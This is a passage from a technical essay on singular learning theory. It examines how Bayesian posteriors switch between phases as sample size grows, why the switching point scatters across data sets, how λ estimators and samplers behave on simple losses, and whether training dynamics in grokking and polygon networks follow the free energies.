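| n | Cross's share, average loss | Standard deviation of the log odds | Data sets in which the cross leads |
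|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | 1.4 | 97% |
| 180 | 90% | 1.9 | 88% |
| 458 | 50% | 3.0 | 50% |
| 704 | 10% | 3.8 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 4.5 | 13% |
| 2,000 | below 0.001% | 6.3 | 1% |

At n = 1,000, the cross holds less than one per cent of the posterior under the average loss, but it holds the larger share in about one data set in seven. At n = 458, the two phases hold equal shares under the average loss, but in nearly half of all data sets one phase or the other holds more than 90 per cent.

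Even as a single data set grows, the odds can pass through 1 several times. Each new observation changes the log odds by a random amount with standard deviation 0.141, while the average fall near the switch is only 0.0086 per observation. The random changes therefore outweigh the average fall over any span shorter than about 270 observations.

### Noise in Bayes factors

Astronomers see the same scatter in the Bayes factors they use to compare models. *Using evidence to make decisions* (2020) simulates a weak spectral line and compares two shapes for it, a Gaussian and a Lorentzian. The first simulated data set gave odds of 335 to 1 for the Lorentzian, but repeating the simulation produced Bayes factors that varied by a surprising amount. *On The Distribution of Bayesian Evidences* (Keeley and Shafieloo, 2021) uses mock supernova and galaxy-clustering data and finds that the range of Bayes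 factors depends strongly on the models and on the number of data points. The formula √(2nΔL) also depends on both.

A switching point calculated from K is a prediction about data sets nobody has drawn yet, so its accuracy depends on how much those data sets vary. Some Bayesians would object that this variation is irrelevant because only the observed data matter, a view that *Extreme data compression for Bayesian model comparison* (2023) mentions. The posterior is correct for each data set, and the objection is fair for inference from one of them, but it doesn't apply to predicting the switching point.

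The same paper explains why the scatter isn't larger. Both models use the same data, so much of the variation in their evidences cancels in the ratio. In the Gaussian-mean model at n = 458, the log likelihood of the true distribution varies between data sets with a standard deviation of 15, but it enters both free energies equally. The difference between the free energies therefore has a standard deviation of only 3.0, which comes from the difference in the models' predictions.

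Jenkins and Peacock (2011), in *The power of Bayesian evidence in astronomy*, recommend measuring this scatter before working hard on an exact evidence ratio. They also warn against deciding by threshold alone. A common threshold for "decisive" evidence is a log odds of 5, or 148 to 1. At n = 458, about one data set in ten would pass it in favor of either the cross or the bowl, although the average loss makes them equally probable.

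### When the mean loss is a good replacement

The usual justification for replacing the empirical loss by its mean, as Chen and colleagues often do, is that the two are close for large n. They are, but the free energy multiplies the difference by n. In the Gaussian-mean model, the empirical loss gap has a relative error of √(2/(nΔL)), and at the switching point this is

√(2 / (Δλ log n_c + c))

The relative error at the switch is therefore 66 per cent for the cross and the bowl. A smaller gap moves the switch to a larger sample size n_c, but the relative error there shrinks only as 1/√(log n_c).

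A larger Δλ reduces the scatter in the switching point between data sets, but more slowly than it narrows the switch in any one posterior. With n_c = 1,000, as in the table, the range between 90 and 10 per cent is about 750 observations for Δλ = 1 and 74 for Δλ = 10. If the lower-loss phase reproduces the truth, the scatter is roughly 630 observations for Δλ = 1 and about 200 for Δλ = 10. With many parameters, each data set would show a fairly abrupt switch, but different data sets would switch at quite different sample sizes.

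The formula √(2nΔL) for the standard deviation of the log odds also requires one phase to reproduce the true distribution. Otherwise, the loss gap alone doesn't determine the standard deviation. If the phases have means μ_A and μ_B, the standard deviation is √n |μ_A − μ_B|, while ΔL is (μ_A² − μ_B²)/2. Means of 0.2 and 0.141 have a loss gap of 0.01, as do means of −0.2 and 0.141, but at n = 458 the standard deviation is 1.3 for the first pair and 7.3 for the second.

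Using the mean loss also introduces a small bias, because a regular phase that contains the truth fits some of the noise in every sample. This raises the log of its integral by 1/2 per parameter on average. For g = w² the average gain is only about 0.16. If each observation consists of two measurements, with means √2 w₁ and √2 w₂ in the bowl, the bowl gains 1 on average and the cross gains almost nothing, so the average log odds reach zero near n = 340 instead of 458. The bias stays bounded as n grows, but here it moves the switch further than the choice between the approximate formulas did.

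Averaging over data sets removes the random term only if we average the log odds. If we average the posterior shares instead, the switch looks even more gradual. The random term alone would change the average share of the cross from 90 to about 80 per cent at n = 180, and from 10 to about 30 per cent at n = 704. Chen and colleagues' experimental plot shows shares averaged over ten data sets, so its switch would be more gradual than the theoretical one even if the free energy formula were exact.

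Their data contain no Gaussian noise, but chance variation in how often each input appears still produces scatter. Each observation activates one of six inputs, and the pentagon ignores one of them. The pentagon's loss is on average 0.285 higher than the hexagon's on observations of the ignored input, and 0.032 lower on the others. Among 601 observations, the ignored input appears about 100 times, with a standard deviation of about 9. A change of one standard deviation in that count changes the log odds by about 2.9. Because any of the six inputs can be the ignored one, the posterior can favor the pentagon that ignores the input with the fewest observations in each data set. This makes the pentagon phase more probable than the average-loss calculation implies, and would delay the switch to the hexagon.

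For the cross and the bowl, ten data sets would give the average log odds at n = 458 with a standard error of about 1, which leaves the switching point uncertain by roughly 110 observations. Reducing that uncertainty to 10 observations would take more than a thousand data sets.

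## What samplers and gradient descent show on these losses

For networks with thousands or millions of parameters, researchers estimate λ from samples of the posterior. They also train networks by gradient descent and test whether training follows the free energies. The one- and two-parameter losses have known answers, so we can use them to check the estimates and the samplers.

### Estimating λ from the average loss

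In a pure power well, n times the average excess loss equals λ. The standard estimator applies this to samples. As *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives it,

λ̂ = nβ × (average of L_n(w) − L_n(w*))

where w* is the minimum of interest and the average runs over the density proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²)

The inverse temperature β weakens the effect of the data, and the resulting density is called a tempered posterior. The γ term keeps samples near w*. Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n, following Watanabe. If K replaces the random loss and γ is zero, the tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior at an effective sample size N = nβ. For example, 9,118 observations give N = 1,000. (Furman and Lau print the factor as 1/β instead of β, which must be a slip, since it would return λ(log n)² for a power well.)

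These are the exact values for γ = 0:

| Loss | N | λ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| w⁴ | 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| w⁶ | 1,000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| w₁²w₂² | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Cross at loss 0.01 and bowl at loss 0 | 458 | 0.5 and 1 | 2.98 |

For w^(2k) the estimate is exactly 1/(2k) at every N.

For w₁²w₂², the estimate is below ½ by 1/(log N + 1.96), as found earlier. A sampler that stays near one point on an arm, away from the crossing, would give about 0.5. The estimate is therefore lower at the crossing, which correctly indicates that the crossing is more degenerate than the arms, but the difference comes from the multiplicity and not from a smaller λ.

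Multiplicity causes a related error in Watanabe's information criterion, which estimates the free energy as the average total loss at β = 1/log n. According to *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019), the free energy has a log log n term when the multiplicity m is above 1, but the expansion of the average total loss does not. For the cross with n = 9,118, the average total loss is 3.53 and the true free energy is 2.97. This excess of 0.56 grows to 0.89 when n is a million.

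The same paper derives the temperature. The free energy is the integral, over inverse temperatures t from 0 to 1, of the average total loss at t, so at some t the average equals the free energy. For w² with a uniform prior on the interval from −1 to 1, the average is 1/(2t) and the free energy is ½ log n + 0.12, which gives t = 1/(log n + 0.24). Setting t to 1/log n drops only the constant 0.24.

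### What tempering does to sampling noise

With real data, the choice of β matters even for a power well. For the normal model with mean w² used earlier, with Z again the standardized sample mean, the exponent of the tempered posterior in terms of u = N^(1/4) w is

−u⁴/2 + √β Z u²

Tempering multiplies the noise by √β, which is 0.33 for n = 10,000. The next table gives the estimate for several samples, with w* set to the best-fitting parameter.

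| Z | Estimate with β = 1 | Estimate with β = 1/log n, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| −1 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.23 |

Without tempering, some samples make a quartic minimum look regular. With tempering, the estimates stay between 0.21 and 0.36, but their noise shrinks only like 1/√(log n), so even a much larger sample would hardly reduce it. For the regular model with mean w, the estimate is exactly ½ for every sample at every β.

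### Keeping the sampler in one well

The estimate of 2.98 for the cross and the bowl is about three times the larger λ. The average total loss, measured from the bowl's minimum, is 4.96 in the cross and 1.00 in the bowl, and the estimate is the mean of the two because each phase holds half of the posterior at N = 458. Most of the cross's 4.96 is the loss gap between the two minima, 458 × 0.01 = 4.58, which has nothing to do with degeneracy.

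Tempering makes this problem more likely, because lowering β brings back a phase that the data have already ruled out. An effective sample size of 458 corresponds to about 3,770 real observations, and with that many, the untempered posterior favors the bowl by more than 10^13 to 1.

The remedy is to sample one phase at a time and measure the loss from that phase's own minimum. This gives 1.00 for the bowl and 0.38 for the cross, which is low only because of the multiplicity. If the sampler starts in the cross but moves to the bowl, and we still subtract the cross's minimum loss, the estimate becomes 1.00 − 4.58, or about −3.6.

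Chen and colleagues got negative estimates in their network because too large a step size let the sampler drop from critical points with high loss into a phase with lower loss. They sampled with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which takes small steps down the gradient and adds random noise to each step. For their table of estimates, they chose smaller steps for each group of critical points, ran ten chains of 10,000 steps per point, and discarded any chain with more than 5 per cent of its samples below the critical point's loss. They estimated 7.7 for the pentagon, 9.0 for the hexagon and 9.9 for the pentagon with one positive bias. The exact values are 7, 8.5 and 8.5.

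They used 5,000 observations, which at β = 1/log n gives an effective sample size of 587. Their formula puts the switch between the pentagon and the hexagon at almost exactly that size, so a sampler free to move between phases would have mixed the two.

The γ term is a softer way to confine the sampler. If another minimum lies a distance 2 away, the penalty there is 2γ, so γ = 1 reduces that minimum's weight only by a factor of 7, and γ = 10 reduces it by about 500 million. But the penalty also narrows the well that we want to measure, and it affects flat wells most. These are exact values at N = 1,000:

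| γ | Estimate for w² | Estimate for w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.247 |
| 10 | 0.498 | 0.225 |
| 100 | 0.476 | 0.096 |

The penalty can also lower the estimate of λ for directions that are regular but shallow. For a loss bw², the estimate is ½ × bN/(bN + γ/2), which is only a quarter when b = γ/(2N). Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, estimated λ for polynomials fitted to 500 points, with γ = 1. The estimates were lower than half the degree, especially when the inputs came from a narrow interval. The model remains regular on a narrow interval because two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval, contrary to Lakkapragada's suggestion that different coefficients then give the same function.

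The shallowness of the loss probably explains at least part of the shortfall. On inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the steepness of the squared error in the coefficient of x³, with the other coefficients fixed, is the average of x⁶, which is 0.0022. With N about 80, that coefficient would contribute 0.13 to the estimate instead of 0.5, and higher powers would contribute almost nothing. The highest degrees tested were also near 1,000, twice the number of data points.

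The method does better in networks with known answers. Furman and Lau applied it to deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices without a nonlinear step, and recovered the theoretical λ for models of up to 100 million parameters. In a small nonlinear network, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics also agreed with a slower sampler that uses the full data set and accepts or rejects each step. These runs started at a parameter that reproduces the data, so they tested the estimate within one phase but not whether the method could find others.

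### The barrier in Carroll's modified loss

With Carroll's modified loss, the posterior switches minima near 17 observations. The barrier at w = −0.27 has a loss of 2.40, which is 2.30 above the minimum at w = 1. At 17 observations, the posterior density at the barrier is therefore exp(−17 × 2.30), or about exp(−39), times the density at that minimum.

A Langevin sampler that changes w by −(ε/2)nK′(w) plus normal noise of variance ε has to climb this barrier by chance. When the barrier is high, the mean time to cross from the right well is approximately

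2π exp(nB) / (n √(K″(1) |K″(−0.27)|))

where B = 2.30 is the barrier height and one step counts as ε/2 units of time. The two second derivatives are 1.48 and −13.4, so at n = 17 the crossing time is about 7 × 10^15. With ε = 0.001 it takes about 1.5 × 10^19 steps, or nearly 500 years at a billion steps per second. Crossing in the other direction takes about as long, because the ratio of the two times equals the posterior odds, which are close to even.

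The sampler therefore misses the switch that direct integration finds. If we start many chains uniformly between −2 and 2, about 57 per cent begin to the right of the barrier, and at these sample sizes practically all of them stay on the side they reach first. The estimated share for the right well would be roughly 57 per cent at both n = 17 and n = 50. That happens to be close to the true share of 52 per cent at n = 17, but at n = 50 the true share is below 5 per cent.

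Tempering lowers the barrier but also changes the odds between the two minima. At β = 1/log 17, the effective sample size is 6 and the barrier is 13.8, low enough for a long run to cross. The samples then fall in the two minima according to the odds for 6 observations instead of 17.

The difficulty is worse for small loss gaps. At any switch nΔL equals Δλ log n + c, so the barrier in the exponent is

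n_c B = (Δλ log n_c + c) × B/ΔL

For C = 0.1, the bracket is 1.7 and the ratio B/ΔL is 23. For C = 0.0001, the switch comes near n = 36,600 and the exponent is about 54,000. A sampler can show a switch only if the barrier is not much higher than the loss gap or if there is a path around the barrier. Such a path is more likely with many parameters.

### The test on polygons

Chen and colleagues' network is such a case. It has 18 parameters (twelve weights and six biases), and the samplers did move between the polygons. At each sample size they generated ten data sets and ran six chains on each with the No-U-Turn Sampler, which uses gradients to propose distant moves. They discarded the first 500 iterations of each chain, ran 5,000 more and kept every tenth, which gave 3,000 samples per data set. They sorted the samples by the number of corners in the shape that the weight vectors span and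 the number of positive biases.

The samples switched from pentagon to hexagon between 600 and 700 observations, close to the predicted 601, but this match is limited evidence.

- The sorting makes mistakes. Chen and colleagues checked it by inspecting clusters of samples, and trust it above 400 observations but not below.
- At n = 4,000 most chains started near the pentagon with a positive bias and rarely left. The hexagon's share then mostly reflected how many chains had started there.
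- The predicted position depends on the scale of the loss. The model density as printed has a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, but the tabulated losses don't include it. Halving the losses would move the prediction to about 1,300.

The observed switch agrees with 601 only if the sampler used the loss without the ½. It probably did, since the theory would otherwise be wrong by a factor of two, but the printed equations don't make this clear.

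Chen and colleagues also ran the experiment with four and five inputs. With four inputs the square has zero loss, and it held most of the posterior at every sample size, as the theory implies. With five inputs the samples switched from the square to the pentagon. The theory is less precise in this case because the loss isn't analytic at the square, and they list four possible values of λ between 4 and 5.5. Using these values with the paper's losses and constants, the predicted switch falls between about 190 and 380 observations.

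The five-input case also tests the rule that only corners of the convex hull can dominate the posterior. The square with one positive bias has a lower loss than the ordinary square (0.0567 against 0.0667), but its λ is higher by 1. For each of the four values of λ, its point lies above the segment from the square to the pentagon. As the rule predicts, it never held the largest share of the samples.

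### Gradient descent on the same network

Gradient descent need not end at the minimum the posterior favors. On Carroll's modified loss, plain gradient descent with small steps ends at w = 1 from any start to the right of w = −0.27, whatever n is. Flatness affects only its speed. On w² the distance to the minimum shrinks exponentially, while on w⁴ the loss after time t is about 1/(64t²). Starting from w = 1, reaching a loss of one in a million takes about 3.5 units of time on w² and 125 on w⁴.

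Training usually uses stochastic gradient descent, which adds noise by estimating the gradient from a small batch of data at each step. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* cites earlier work showing that, with a constant step size, this noise can often be approximated by Langevin dynamics or a tempered posterior. Barriers between minima affect such a process, as they affect a sampler.

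Chen and colleagues trained their network this way on 1,000 observations in batches of 20. One set of runs started close to a square, and another set of 400 runs started at samples from the posterior for n = 100. The loss plateaued and then dropped, and the plateaus matched the critical points that dominate the posterior. In a typical run, the network went from a square with positive biases to the pentagon, and the estimated λ rose each time the loss dropped.

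None of the runs went from the pentagon to the hexagon. For 1,000 observations, Chen and colleagues' free energy formula makes the hexagon about 1,700 times as probable as the pentagon, so a sampler that mixed well would spend nearly all its time there. Some runs instead went from the pentagon to the pentagon with a positive bias. That configuration has a lower loss, but at the same sample size the formula makes the ordinary pentagon about 31 times as probable. In both cases training departed from the posterior for its data. Chen and colleagues suggest that the transition to the hexagon may have a low probability per step, and mention distance and high barriers as reasons why a Bayesian transition may have no counterpart in training.

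Under the weaker Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, if training moves a network from one phase to another, the posterior also switches between the same two phases at some sample size. A switch in the posterior doesn't have to occur in training, so the missing transition to the hexagon doesn't contradict the hypothesis. The sample sizes don't have to match either, so the posterior's switch from the pentagon to the pentagon with a positive bias near n = 1,590 counts as an antecedent for training on 1,000 observations.

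By their analysis, all the observed transitions have antecedents except possibly two between squares, where the switch would come at such small n that the result depends on the constants. This is encouraging but not a severe test, because the loss gaps between the polygons are far below the Δλ/e limit for a switch, so nearly any move to lower loss and higher λ would pass. A move during training to a phase with both lower loss and lower λ would be a bigger problem for the hypothesis, because only the constants could then produce a switch.

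### Later tests

Lakkapragada asked whether free energies predict how long training takes to change phase. The idea comes from chemistry, where the Arrhenius law makes the rate of a reaction depend exponentially on the energy barrier. Lakkapragada's version relates the number of training steps r between two phases to their difference in free energy:

r ∝ exp(β_eff × (F_before − F_after))

where β_eff is a constant that depends on training settings such as the step size.

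The first experiment used addition modulo 53, a task on which networks can grok, meaning that they fit the training examples early and start to generalize only much later. Of 500 trained networks, 168 grokked. A line fitted to log r against the difference in free energy sloped downward with a low R², so the free energy difference explained little of the variation in timing. Lakkapragada calls the slope consistent with the hypothesis. But the printed formula gives an upward slope when β_eff is positive, so a sign seems to be missing somewhere.

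The second experiment trained 60 networks of the kind Chen and colleagues studied. The line sloped upward when transitions were detected after smoothing the loss curve, and downward when they were detected by a simpler method. Lakkapragada judged this result inconclusive.

Neither experiment measured a barrier, and Lakkapragada lists doing so as future work. Barriers matter because the free energy difference between two phases can't determine how long crossing takes, although the two might correlate across similar networks. In Carroll's equal-loss example, the free energy difference grows from 1.6 at n = 10 to 2.8 at n = 1,000, while the barrier in the exponent grows from 14 to 1,400. At the switch in his modified loss, the free energies are equal, but crossing still takes about 10^19 steps.

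*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* uses λ to rank solutions that fit the training data almost perfectly, and attributes the timing of the move between them to the training dynamics. The sample size stays fixed, so a change in n doesn't cause the move. The experiments trained two-layer networks with squared activations on modular addition and estimated λ from the training data alone. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the estimate rose to a peak and then fell, while training accuracy hardly changed and accuracy on held-out examples rose sharply.

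The falling estimate fits the claim that training moves from a memorizing solution with a higher λ to a generalizing one with a lower λ, but the formulas in the same paper don't establish this order. For a network with H hidden units and addition modulo p, the memorizing solution has a λ of at most pH/2, and a generic generalizing solution has a λ of H(3p − 1)/2. The experiment used p = 53 and H = 1,024, which gives about 27,000 and 81,000. These values aren't strictly comparable, because the first treats the hidden weights as fixed. The paper also notes that a solution with fewer distinct neurons has a smaller λ, but the generalizing solution would have to use no more than 343 of the 1,024 to fall below 27,000. The evidence for the order is therefore the measured curves, and the paper says that a complete link between the posterior and stochastic gradient descent remains open.

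A move to lower λ also differs from the transitions between polygons, in which λ rises. If the generalizing solution has the lower expected loss too, such a move is a problem for the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis.

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, gives a pattern closer to that of the polygons. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* trained an agent to find cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the training episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability, then headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. At each change its regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward, fell sharply and the estimated λ rose. The free energy formula predicts this order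 as n increases, but the experiment followed the agent over training steps, not increasing n, and didn't compare the timing of a change with a calculated switching point.
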